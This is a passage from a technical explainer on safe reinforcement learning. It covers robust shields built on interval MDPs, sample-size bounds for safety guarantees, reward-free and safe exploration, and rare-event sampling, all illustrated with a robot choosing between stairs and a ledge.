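The model checker then computes the risk in each state for the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow, assuming that the agent takes the safest action:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

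Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions that fit within the intervals, and $\beta$ is 1 in every unsafe state. To find the worst distribution, the model checker first gives each next state its lower limit. It then adds as much of the remaining probability as possible to the most dangerous next state, then to the second most dangerous, and so on until the total is 1. It repeats the calculation until the values converge.

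If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, this worst-case risk is at least the real risk in every state, though it can overestimate that risk. If nobody has sampled the ledge, its worst-case risk is 1, and a shield that uses this value blocks it. The robot's original model also had no data about falls there, but assigned them a probability of 0.

### The guarantee in *Robust Shielding*

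Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield on such a model. The shield tracks a risk budget, the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. At each step, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and divides the budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts these choices only if the expected budget at the next step, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget.

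Suppose the robot is at the junction with a budget of 0.05, and the worst-case risk is 0.04 on the stairs and 0.6 on the ledge. The robot may always take the stairs. It may also take the ledge with probability $q$, provided that $0.6q + 0.04(1-q) \le 0.05$, so $q$ can be at most about 1.8%. The budget also accounts for risks taken earlier in the episode, but the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues does not.

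The main theorem is that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that complies with the shield stays within the risk limit in the real environment. This holds at any stage of training, however much the policy has changed. A second theorem is that the shield rules out no policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals, provided that the worst-case risks are exact and each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to only one real sequence.

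The method requires the part of the environment that matters for safety to have a finite abstraction. The developer needs a simulator, at least of that abstraction, to draw samples for every state and action. They must also know either which transitions are possible (the graph of the MDP) or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

The theorem also assumes that each abstract state and action has a single true distribution over next abstract states, so it doesn't automatically cover a learned latent model in which real states with different behaviour share a latent state. More samples would narrow the intervals around the average behaviour, but the behaviour at the damaged spot on the floor would remain outside them. The developer would have to widen the intervals by a known limit on how much behaviour varies within each latent state, which again requires the regularity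 assumption.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs, and *Pacman*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, at an overall confidence of 95%. For comparison, they tested a shield that used the true probabilities and one that used single estimates without intervals.

With the fewest samples, some robust shields couldn't be built, for example in a slippery version of *Pacman*, because the intervals were so wide that no policy met the risk limit in the worst case. Once there were enough samples to build a shield, the agents met the required safety probability but earned low rewards. Their rewards rose with the sample size and came close to those of agents using a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents using the shield without intervals often earned high rewards with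 little data, but they frequently missed the safety target at small and moderate sample sizes.

The comparison is good evidence that ignoring sampling error makes a shield unsafe. It is weaker evidence that the robust shields meet strict limits, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes, with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation show only that the risk is probably below about 6%. For stricter limits, one has to rely on the proof and its assumptions.

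### How many samples before an action is allowed

We can calculate how long a robust shield blocks an action that is in fact perfectly safe. Suppose the action always leads to the same safe state and there is no further danger after it. After $n$ samples without a fall, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the fall probability is

$$1-\left(\frac{\delta}{2\psi}\right)^{1/n}$$

The table shows how many samples bring this below a given risk limit in the model with 512 states and 2 actions, at $\delta = 0.05$. With a known graph, each action has three possible next states, so $\psi$ is 3,072. With an unknown graph, any state could follow any other, so $\psi$ is 524,288.

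| Risk limit | Samples, known graph | Samples, unknown graph |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 229 | 329 |
| 1% | 1,167 | 1,678 |
| 0.1% | 11,714 | 16,851 |

After 10 samples, the fewest in the experiments, the upper limit for this safe action would still be 69% even with a known graph, so it is not surprising that some shields couldn't be built.

Actions with a small real risk take longer. If the graph is known and the limit is 5%, 850 attempts on the stairs with 17 falls, matching the true rate of 2%, would bring the upper bound on the risk down to about 4.9%. The shield would therefore block the stairs for several hundred attempts, even though their risk is less than half the limit.

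Longer routes need more samples because the worst-case risks at each step add up. If a fall is possible at each of 100 steps, keeping the total risk below 5% requires an upper limit of about 0.05% per step. With a known graph and no observed falls, that takes roughly 23,000 samples per pair, or 23 million for the whole model. That is far fewer than the 20 billion needed for a global loss of 0.0005, because the upper limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when no falls are observed, whereas Hoeffding's error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the upper limit covers only the risk of a fall and doesn't show that the model is accurate about anything else.

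Brorholt and colleagues describe an alternative for cases where the interval contains the limit. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect the missing data but exposes it to a 30% risk if the upper figure is the true one. When the agent can learn only by acting, as in their adaptive shielding experiments, the developer has to choose between accepting that risk and leaving the data uncollected. A simulator that can start in any state avoids this choice if it is accurate.

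### Where other shields assume that the model is accurate

Some shields for larger environments come with theorems that assume the error is small instead of estimating it. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses DreamerV3, a neural world model that learns to predict what happens next in an Atari game. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in the world model. If more than five contain a violation, a backup policy takes over.

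Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem guarantees that the estimated risk over the next $n$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of the real risk, with high probability, if the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states is at most $\varepsilon/n$ in every state. One-step errors accumulate as they do in the coupling bound. They call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in states relevant to safety. The assumption covers every state but only one policy, because the next-state distributions already include that policy's choice of action.

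Their experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and looked 30 steps ahead, so the theorem would need an error of at most 0.003 in every state. They also give a formula for the number of samples this takes when the states are few enough to list. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, at $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 11 million tries of each action in a single state, unless the policy almost never takes that action. Their agents trained for 10 million steps on games with far more states. The sample of 512 futures is also small for the theorem, since at $\varepsilon = 0.09$ it leaves a 25% chance that the estimate is off by more than the allowed error.

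The shield still reduced violations over the whole of training, from 427,476 to 10,936 in *Kung-Fu Master* and from 877,499 to 66,248 in *Double Dunk*. The reduction was smaller in *Enduro*, from 167,933 to 132,147, and an ordinary algorithm without a world model had only 108,000. Each result comes from a single run. The results show that an inaccurate model can prevent many violations, but thousands remained in every game, so the results don't support the assumption that the model is accurate everywhere.

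*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a later method for small environments, has an even stronger condition. It proves that its shield is safe for any task policy, as long as the shield correctly determines whether the backup policy could recover after each proposed action. If the shield uses a learned model for this, the model's error must be at most $\varepsilon'/H$ at every state and action. Here $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, and $\varepsilon'$ must be below the risk allowed at a single step.

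Dividing a total risk of 5% evenly over an episode of 100 steps leaves 0.0005 per step. With $H = 10$, the model's error then has to be below 0.00005 at every state-action pair. For 512 states and 2 actions, the published formula requires about two trillion visits to each pair if we set its unspecified constant to 1, far more than any experiment could collect. In the tests, the shield still reached its target safety probability in almost every small environment, and it missed mainly in those with more states. As with the latent models in ViZDoom, good results in practice don't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

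*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not require the model's error to be small everywhere. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity together with its own uncertainty, which is usually larger where there is little data. Before the agent acts, a shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and a backup controller then took over for $N$ steps. The shield permits the action only if the predicted region for the state stays within the safe set and ends inside a set that the backup controller never leaves.

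This theorem requires the model to be calibrated along the predicted recovery path for every possible disturbance. The model may be inaccurate as long as its stated uncertainty covers the error. Calibration depends on the usual regularity assumptions for Gaussian processes, and the theorem also assumes Lipschitz dynamics and roughly Gaussian uncertainty. The developer must supply the backup controller and its safe set in advance.

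The shielded agents had some violations earlier in training, before the model was well calibrated, but none in any of the ten environments at the end. In one environment, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state coordinates, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it.

### Properties with no time limit

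All the sample sizes so far depend on a limited horizon. Without one, even a tiny global loss guarantees nothing. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose an algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions. It can do so only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the property holds, as is true of "the robot doesn't fall in the next 100 steps" but not of "the robot never falls".

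The argument uses two environments that are almost identical. An agent starts in state $g$ and can take action 1 or action 2. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a bad state with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$ and chooses again. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects. An agent that always takes the right action never reaches the bad state, while one that always takes the wrong action is certain to reach it eventually.

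Until the agent has seen a transition out of $g$, nothing distinguishes the two environments, and it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that any algorithm that succeeds in both with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs at least

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. At $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 230 for $p = 0.01$ and 2.3 million for $p$ equal to one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Being able to sample any state and action at will doesn't help.

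The example also shows why a small global loss isn't enough. If a model of the first environment is used in the second, its error is only $p$ at either action. If $p$ were one in a million, the model would be excellent by any standard in the earlier sections. But the model gives an agent that always takes action 1 a probability of 0 of ending up in the bad state, when the agent is certain to end up there. The errors accumulate over an unlimited number of steps.

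The problem doesn't arise for the robot's fall probability per episode, because the developer knows that each step has a 1% chance of a reset. Only about four episodes in 100,000 last longer than 1,000 steps, so ignoring later steps hardly changes the result. Discounting has a similar effect. *RECREG* instead assumes that any unacceptable danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps.

Another way to remove the obstacle is to know a minimum probability, $p_{min}$, for every possible transition, because enough samples can then rule out transitions that have never been observed. Without $p_{min}$, the interval for an unobserved transition has an upper limit above zero, however many samples there are. A worst-case model checker then computes a risk of 1, because a fall that has even a tiny probability at every step is certain over unlimited time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rule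 out unobserved transitions when the lower limits of the observed ones add up to more than $1-p_{min}$, which leaves less than $p_{min}$ for any other transition. With $p_{min} = 0.01$, an action that always leads to the same state needs 1,678 samples in the 512-state model, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $1/p_{min}$.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use the same assumption to estimate the probability of eventually reaching a state. They report that earlier methods with such guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states, while theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. Their method also works with a known graph in place of $p_{min}$. However, a known graph doesn't limit how rare a possible transition can be, so it may still be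 impossible to fix the necessary number of samples in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that a run with a limited time budget may return an error of 1, which provides no guarantee.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses another parameter, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy approaches satisfying the property. This time grows as the critical transition probability shrinks, so it provides much the same missing information about the environment.

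The samples can't confirm that a declared minimum is correct. Suppose the developer declares $p_{min} = 0.01$, but the robot falls on the ramp with probability 0.001. There is a 19% chance that it never falls in 1,678 attempts. The method would then remove falls on the ramp from the model, and the model checker would find no risk there over any length of time.

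## What guarantees lie between the average and the worst case?

Measuring the average error over the old policy's visits takes minutes, but that average gives the ledge almost no weight. Bounding the error at every state and action takes decades of sampling. Other guarantees cover more than the average and need fewer samples than the full bound. They differ mainly in where the samples come from, which also determines which policies each guarantee covers.

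### Measuring again under the shield

The simplest approach is to freeze the embedding, the latent model, the latent policy and the shield, then run the shielded policy in the building and estimate its transition loss from the new transitions. The coupling bound then applies directly to the shielded policy, without a density ratio. About 15,000 steps, or 25 minutes, are enough to estimate the surrogate loss to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The resets still keep the surrogate above 0.0198, so the number of falls in those 150 or so episodes is again more informative than the loss.

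If the shield sends the robot over the ledge, the measurement causes only a few falls. If the real risk were 2%, the probability of three or more falls in the first ten episodes would be about 0.1%, so the developer can stop at the third fall. At the ledge's risk of 50%, there is a 95% chance of at least three falls within ten episodes.

The loss has to be estimated on transitions that were not used to fit the model, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the developer fixed the model before drawing the samples. Suppose a model has seen each of many state-action pairs exactly once, and each pair has two equally likely outcomes. Counting gives the observed outcome a probability of 1, so the surrogate transition loss on the training data is 0, even though it is supposed to be an upper bound on the true loss, which is 0.5. On new transitions the surrogate averages 0.5, and the bound holds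 again.

Choosing the shield from the data has a similar effect. Suppose there are 20 routes, each with a real fall probability of 10%, and the robot has tried each one 20 times. On average, about 2.4 routes will show no falls. A shield that permits only those routes has no falls in the data, but the real probability of falling is still 10%.

If the measurement looks bad, the developer will revise the shield and measure again. Suppose every revision is slightly too dangerous, and each test wrongly passes such a shield with probability 0.05. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. The developer can prevent this buildup by dividing the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the rounds, for instance by giving round $k$ a share of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many rounds there are. The number of samples needed per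 round grows slowly. An estimate to within 0.05 takes about 600 samples in a single test and about 1,540 in the tenth round. Every round needs new samples, though the developer can add the old ones to the training data.

In the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues, the estimator with a formal guarantee allows an error probability of 0.1 at each update instead of dividing $\delta$ in this way. After ten updates, these probabilities sum to 1, so the union bound no longer guarantees anything about whether all the intervals used so far were correct.

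The result also covers only one shielded policy. Suppose the risk limit is 0.03, so the shield permits both the stairs and the ledge. The robot still takes the stairs in 999 of 1,000 episodes, and the new measurement looks as good as the old one. If the robot learns in further training that the ledge is quicker, the shield won't prevent the switch, and the measurement will no longer apply to the robot's policy.

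### Letting each new policy collect data

Measuring a model's error again can reveal that the model is bad but doesn't improve it. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) studies how to collect training data when the policy derived from the model will visit different states than the policy that supplied the data.

They begin with the usual procedure. The developer draws a batch of state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\nu$, fits a model, and computes a policy $\hat\pi$ that is good in the model. If $J$ is the expected discounted cost in the real environment, then for any other policy $\pi'$

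$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{plan} + \frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,K\,\varepsilon_{model}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{plan}$ is the planner's own error, $\varepsilon_{model}$ is twice the transition loss under $\nu$, and $K$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of the one-step cost. The numbers $c_{\hat\pi}$ and $c_{\pi'}$ are the largest density ratios between each policy's visits and $\nu$.

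The bound reasonably depends on $c_{\pi'}$, since nobody can expect to match a policy that mostly operates where there is no data. The dependence on $c_{\hat\pi}$ is a problem because the developer doesn't know $\hat\pi$ when choosing $\nu$, and the planner may send the robot where there is little data, as it did with the ledge. With a single batch, Ross and Bagnell find that the best choice is often to sample uniformly, but $c_{\hat\pi}$ can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs.

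Their alternative adapts DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm. In each round, half of the new samples come from $\nu$ and half from running the current policy. The developer then updates the model using all the data so far and computes the next policy. This removes $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the bound. Let $e_\pi$ be the model's average error over the current policy's visits and $e_\nu$ its average error under $\nu$. The comparison with $\pi'$ depends on $e_\pi + c_{\pi'}e_\nu$, which is at most $c_{\pi'}(e_\pi+e_\nu)$ because $c_{\pi'}$ is at least 1. The average error on the new data is $(e_\pi+e_\nu)/2$. So the developer needs a low error on the kind of data they are already collecting, and a $\nu$ that covers at least one good policy.

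In the robot's building, this corrects the model's error about the ledge, but only after the robot has fallen, as with the shield that wrongly permitted the ledge. Meanwhile, the samples from $\nu$ keep the model accurate on the stairs.

The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to a mixture that picks one of the policies at random for each run. It doesn't always apply to the last policy, although Ross and Bagnell expect that one to do well in practice. The mixture also includes the mistakes of early policies. If one of 100 policies takes the ledge and the others take the stairs, the mixture's fall probability is about 2.5%.

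The factor $K$ is also large. It is 9,900 when one-step costs are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so a guarantee to within 0.05 needs a transition loss below about 0.0000025, even when $c_{\pi'} = 1$. The theorem is more useful as a reason to collect data this way than as a source of numerical guarantees, and a developer would still want new measurements under the final policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, which had to either hover or circle a point with its nose towards it. They compared three exploration distributions and repeated each experiment 20 times. The iterative method learned to fly well with all three, whereas batch learning did well at hovering with only one of them. An older iterative method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round stopped improving early. These results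 are average costs on test flights, so they are stronger evidence for the claim about learning than for any claim about rare crashes.

### Covering every state that some policy can reach

Iterative collection gathers data under the policies that the planner happens to produce. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a dataset good enough for any policy and any reward specified later. If the reward is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, their guarantee applies to fall probabilities.

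Some states are so hard to reach that nobody can collect enough data there. Jin and colleagues therefore look at the highest probability with which any policy could be in state $s$ at step $h$ of an episode:

$$\lambda_h(s) = \max_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_h = s)$$

They call the state significant at that step if $\lambda_h(s)$ is at least a threshold $\rho$. This probability differs from the old policy's share of visits. The old policy takes the ledge in one episode out of 1,000, but another policy could take it in almost every episode, so the ledge is as significant as the stairs. A service tunnel is insignificant at a threshold of one in 100,000 if the robot can enter it only when a door fails, which happens once in a million episodes whatever the robot does.

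The algorithm first learns how to reach each state. For each state and step, it sets the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible. Once at the target, the agent picks its action at random, so that the data include every action. The algorithm then pools all these policies, runs policies drawn at random from the pool for many episodes, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting.

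Let $\mu_h$ be the distribution of the resulting data at step $h$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \;\le\; 2SAH$$

for every policy, every action and every significant state. This is a limit on the density ratio that holds for all policies at once. If the data contain few visits to a state, no policy can visit it often enough for the poor estimate there to matter much.

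The model's probabilities may be completely wrong in insignificant states, but the total effect is small. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, each is reached with probability below $\rho$, and an error there changes the total reward by at most $H$. Choosing $\rho = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ therefore keeps the total effect below $\varepsilon/2$. With enough data for the remaining states, the model's predicted value from the start of an episode is within $\varepsilon$ of the real value for every reward and every policy, including shielded policies and those a planner chose by exploiting the model. The guarantee applies only from the start of an episode, so it does not cover a robot that is already in the service tunnel.

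It may seem surprising that one dataset can cover so many policies. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give a short argument for environments where every state is reachable. Among all possible policies, take the one whose visit probabilities $\mu^*_h(s,a)$ make the sum of their logarithms as large as possible. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so this policy can't neglect any pair. Because the sum is at its maximum, a small shift towards any other policy $\pi$ can't increase it, which means that

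$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{\mu^\pi_h(s,a)-\mu^*_h(s,a)}{\mu^*_h(s,a)} \;\le\; 0$$

The density ratios between $\pi$ and this exploration policy therefore add up to at most $SAH$. Computing the exploration policy exactly requires knowing the transition probabilities, so the practical algorithms approximate it while they learn.

### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, plus a term that matters less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Later algorithms reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ and then to $H^3$, a 10,000-fold reduction in total for episodes of 100 steps. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do better than $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, apart from constants and logarithms, if the transition probabilities may differ between steps of an episode.

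These formulas allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so returns can be as large as $H$, whereas a fall probability is at most 1. When returns are at most 1 and transition probabilities don't change during the episode, a 2021 algorithm that Ridel and Cohen cite needs about $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With 512 states, 2 actions and an error of 0.05, this is 210 million episodes, or 66 years for the robot, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the full uniform bound, the same accuracy took 64 years.

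So reward-free exploration doesn't save the robot any time, but nobody has to place it in chosen states, and the guarantee doesn't depend on collecting enough samples from states the robot can hardly reach. In a building with a sealed service tunnel, the robot could never establish a uniform bound from its own episodes, because it could never sample the tunnel.

The factor $S^2$ comes from allowing any reward. Suppose an action can lead to 500 rooms. The estimated probabilities of the rooms will all be slightly off, and for a reward fixed in advance most of these errors cancel. But a reward chosen after seeing the data could be placed on exactly the rooms whose estimated probabilities are too low, and then the errors add up. There must therefore be enough data to estimate the whole distribution over next states accurately.

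A developer who can list the properties in advance can use a variant called reward-agnostic exploration, which saves a factor of $S$ as long as the list isn't too long. But the saving is in the leading term. Ridel and Cohen's bound for this variant is

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

and the first term is the larger one only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. For 512 states and 100 steps that is about 0.00002, for returns of up to 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second term is about 10,000 times as large as the first. Ridel and Cohen did reduce the second term substantially compared with an earlier algorithm, which had $H^6A^4S^4/\varepsilon$ there, but at accuracies that a safety engineer might ask for it still dominates.

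As with the uniform bound, these counts refer to real states, and there must be finitely many of them. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the idea to environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. The agent explores by seeking out state-action pairs it is still uncertain about. A developer would again have to make an assumption about states without data, in this case that the features are adequate there.

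### Exploring outside a simulator

Reward-free exploration is dangerous for a real robot because it learns to reach every state as reliably as possible. If "fallen at the bottom of the ledge" is one of the states, the algorithm as written will train a policy to get there. A developer can remove such states from the targets, since what happens after a fall no longer affects the fall probability. But the ledge must remain a target, because the developer needs data on how often the robot falls from it.

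Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, add a safety limit to the exploration. They point out that an agent that starts with no information can't avoid breaking such a limit, and they assume that the developer already has a baseline policy that stays within it by a known margin. This policy might be an existing controller or one learned from expert demonstrations.

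At first, the agent follows the baseline but takes random actions, rarely enough to stay within the margin. It uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities and to compute an upper bound on the model's prediction error for any policy. Once the predictions for the baseline are accurate enough, the agent considers other policies. Among those whose predicted cost plus error bound stays within the safety limit, it runs the one with the largest error bound, since running that policy should provide the most information. It stops when no permitted policy has a large error bound.

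Suppose the limit is a 5% fall probability per episode, and the baseline always takes the stairs, where the fall probability is 2%. The robot has no data on the ledge, so the fall probability there could be as high as 1. It can still cross the ledge in a proportion $q$ of episodes as long as $q + 0.02(1-q) \le 0.05$, which allows $q$ to be about 3.1%. If we ignore the allowance for random actions, the 738 crossings needed to estimate the ledge's fall probability to within 0.05 would take about 24,000 episodes, or just under three days. They took 85 days with the old policy.

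The mixing also helps to explain why the safety limit requires so few extra samples. A policy that is much too dangerous to use in every episode can be used in a small share of them, and those episodes still supply data. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of episodes matches that of comparable methods without a safety limit, up to constant factors. However, the share shrinks as the baseline's risk approaches the limit. If that risk were 4.9%, the robot could cross the ledge in only about one episode in 950.

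The guarantee of "zero constraint violation" is also weaker than it may seem. The constraint limits the expected cost of each episode's policy, so a robot that falls in 5% of episodes satisfies it. Over the 210 million episodes calculated above, that would allow about 10 million falls. Even with a safety limit, exploration on this scale is realistic only in a simulator.

### Sampling rare dangerous states on purpose

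If the simulator can start an episode in any state, the developer can place the robot on the ledge. Estimating its fall probability to within 0.05 then takes 738 episodes instead of 738,000, and each can end after one step. Multiplying that estimate by the probability of reaching the ledge gives the ledge's contribution to the risk of falling in an ordinary episode. Here the developer knows from the policy that the probability of reaching the ledge is 0.001. In general, the developer has to estimate it from ordinary episodes, which don't need to include any falls.

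If the simulator can start only at the junction, the developer can use importance sampling, which changes how often the robot makes each choice there and reweights the results to compensate. If the robot takes the ledge in half of the simulated episodes, it does so 500 times as often as under the real policy, so each fall from the ledge counts as 1/500 of a fall. After 1,476 episodes with about 738 crossings and 369 falls, the estimate is $369/500/1{,}476 = 0.0005$, which is the correct probability per episode.

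Importance splitting is useful when a danger develops gradually. Suppose the robot falls only after drifting across a wide landing, past two marks on the floor, to an unguarded edge. One run in ten reaches the first mark, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the edge, where the robot falls half the time. The developer simulates 1,000 runs and saves the states of the roughly 100 that reach the first mark. They start 1,000 new runs from these saved states, save the ones that reach the second mark, and repeat the process for the edge and then the fall. Multiplying the four observed proportions gives a fall probability of about 0.0005.

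The 4,000 partial runs in this example give a standard error of about 17% of the estimate, if all the saved states at a mark have the same prospects. Ordinary simulation would need about 71,000 full episodes for the same precision. Splitting wouldn't help with the robot's original choice between the stairs and the ledge, because the robot makes that choice in a single step, with no intermediate stage at which to save the run.

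All three techniques assume that the developer knows roughly where the danger is. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to search for it automatically. Random testing can miss failures entirely, so the method concentrates tests on situations chosen to make the agent fail. Because failures are rare, the search has few examples to learn from, so the method also reuses data from the agent's training. On humanoid control and simulated driving, it found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than standard evaluation, in minutes to hours instead of days.

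Their estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose a search concentrates on the stairs and tries the ledge in only one run out of 100,000. To correct for trying the ledge so rarely, the estimate counts each fall from it as 100 falls. But a test with 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of never trying the ledge, and its estimate then leaves out the ledge. A search that finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places, so it is weaker evidence of safety than a search that finds failures is of danger.

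The simulator also has errors. If the real ledge is wet and the simulated one is dry, 738 crossings give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. The results of directed sampling apply to the policy and simulator that the developer tested, though the data on the ledge remain useful for other policies that go there.

### Blocking what the data don't cover

If there is no simulator and testing dangerous actions on the real robot is unacceptable, the developer can treat every action with too little data as unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues do this in offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed. As Brorholt and colleagues describe the method, it turns the data into an interval MDP and bases the shield on the worst probabilities within the intervals.

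Suppose the dataset consists of 2,000 episodes under the old policy, with two crossings of the ledge. Even if neither crossing ended in a fall, the 95% upper limit on the fall probability would be 99.7% in the model with 512 states and a known graph, so the shield would block the ledge. The stairs have almost 2,000 attempts, more than enough to show that their risk is below 5%.

The shield continues to protect the robot during further training, unlike a new measurement, because its limits apply to actions rather than to one policy. Several permitted risks in one episode can still add up to more than the limit, unless the shield keeps a risk budget like that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

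The drawback is that the robot can never use an action that the dataset doesn't cover, even one as safe as the ramp. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound how much reward their shield can lose compared with the best safe policy, but the bound depends on the largest error that the intervals allow at any state and action. A single state-action pair without data can therefore make the bound useless, even though the safety guarantee still holds. Safe policy improvement methods for fixed datasets have a related difficulty. Delgrange and colleagues note in *Deep SPI* that these methods usually need error bounds at every state-action pair and assume a finite table of states.

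A shield of this kind also needs a rule for states where every action lacks data. Brorholt and colleagues' fallback rule permits the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. If there is almost no data, the worst-case probability of staying safe can be close to zero for every action. The rule then permits all of them, so even a very cautious shield blocks nothing. In their experiments, the shields based on worst cases relied mostly on this rule until the first update after 1,000 episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method builds no shield in such a case, which is less convenient, but the developer at least learns that the data are insufficient.

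As with the damaged spot on the floor, the method fails if the embedding merges places with different risks. If the ledge shares a latent state with a frequently visited strip of floor, that state has many samples and a low average risk, so the shield lets the robot onto the ledge.

### Errors outside a set of small probability

Some guarantees hold despite gaps in the data, as long as the gaps have a small total probability. Such guarantees are common for symbolic abstractions, which control engineers use for continuous systems. A symbolic abstraction divides the state space into cells and lists the cells that may follow each cell and action, without needing their probabilities. If the list is complete, a controller that avoids every listed path to a dangerous cell is safe.

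A developer can check the list of transitions by drawing new states and actions from some distribution $\nu$, running one step from each, and looking for a next cell that isn't on the list. If $n$ tests find none, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that a missing transition occurs in fewer than $3/n$ of such tests. If 30,000 tests find none, the abstraction is probably approximately correct, meaning that, with 95% confidence, at least 99.99% of steps drawn this way follow the list.

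The developer needs to know which distribution the 99.99% refers to. Suppose the list leaves out the fall from the ledge. If the developer samples tests from the old policy's visits, each test has a probability of 0.000005 of revealing the omission, so about 600,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer draws positions uniformly from the floor, and the ledge makes up 0.01% of its area, about 60,000 tests are enough. If every test starts on the ledge, five are enough. After 30,000 tests that reveal no omission, the developer could make the same claim about 99.99% of steps under either of the first two distributions, and the entire ledge could still be among the exceptions.

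A planner can send the robot straight to the exceptions even when the error is averaged over a uniform distribution. If the exceptions have probability $\varepsilon$ under $\nu$, and a policy's density ratio relative to $\nu$ is at most $w$, then up to a fraction $w\varepsilon$ of that policy's steps may be exceptions.

Drawing the tests from data collected by reward-free exploration limits this ratio for every policy. Jin and colleagues show that the limit is $2SAH$, so the chance that an episode includes a missing transition at a significant state is at most $2SAH^2\varepsilon$. With $S = 512$ states, $A = 2$ actions and $H = 100$ steps, keeping this chance below 0.05 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$, and establishing that takes 1.2 billion tests without an omission.
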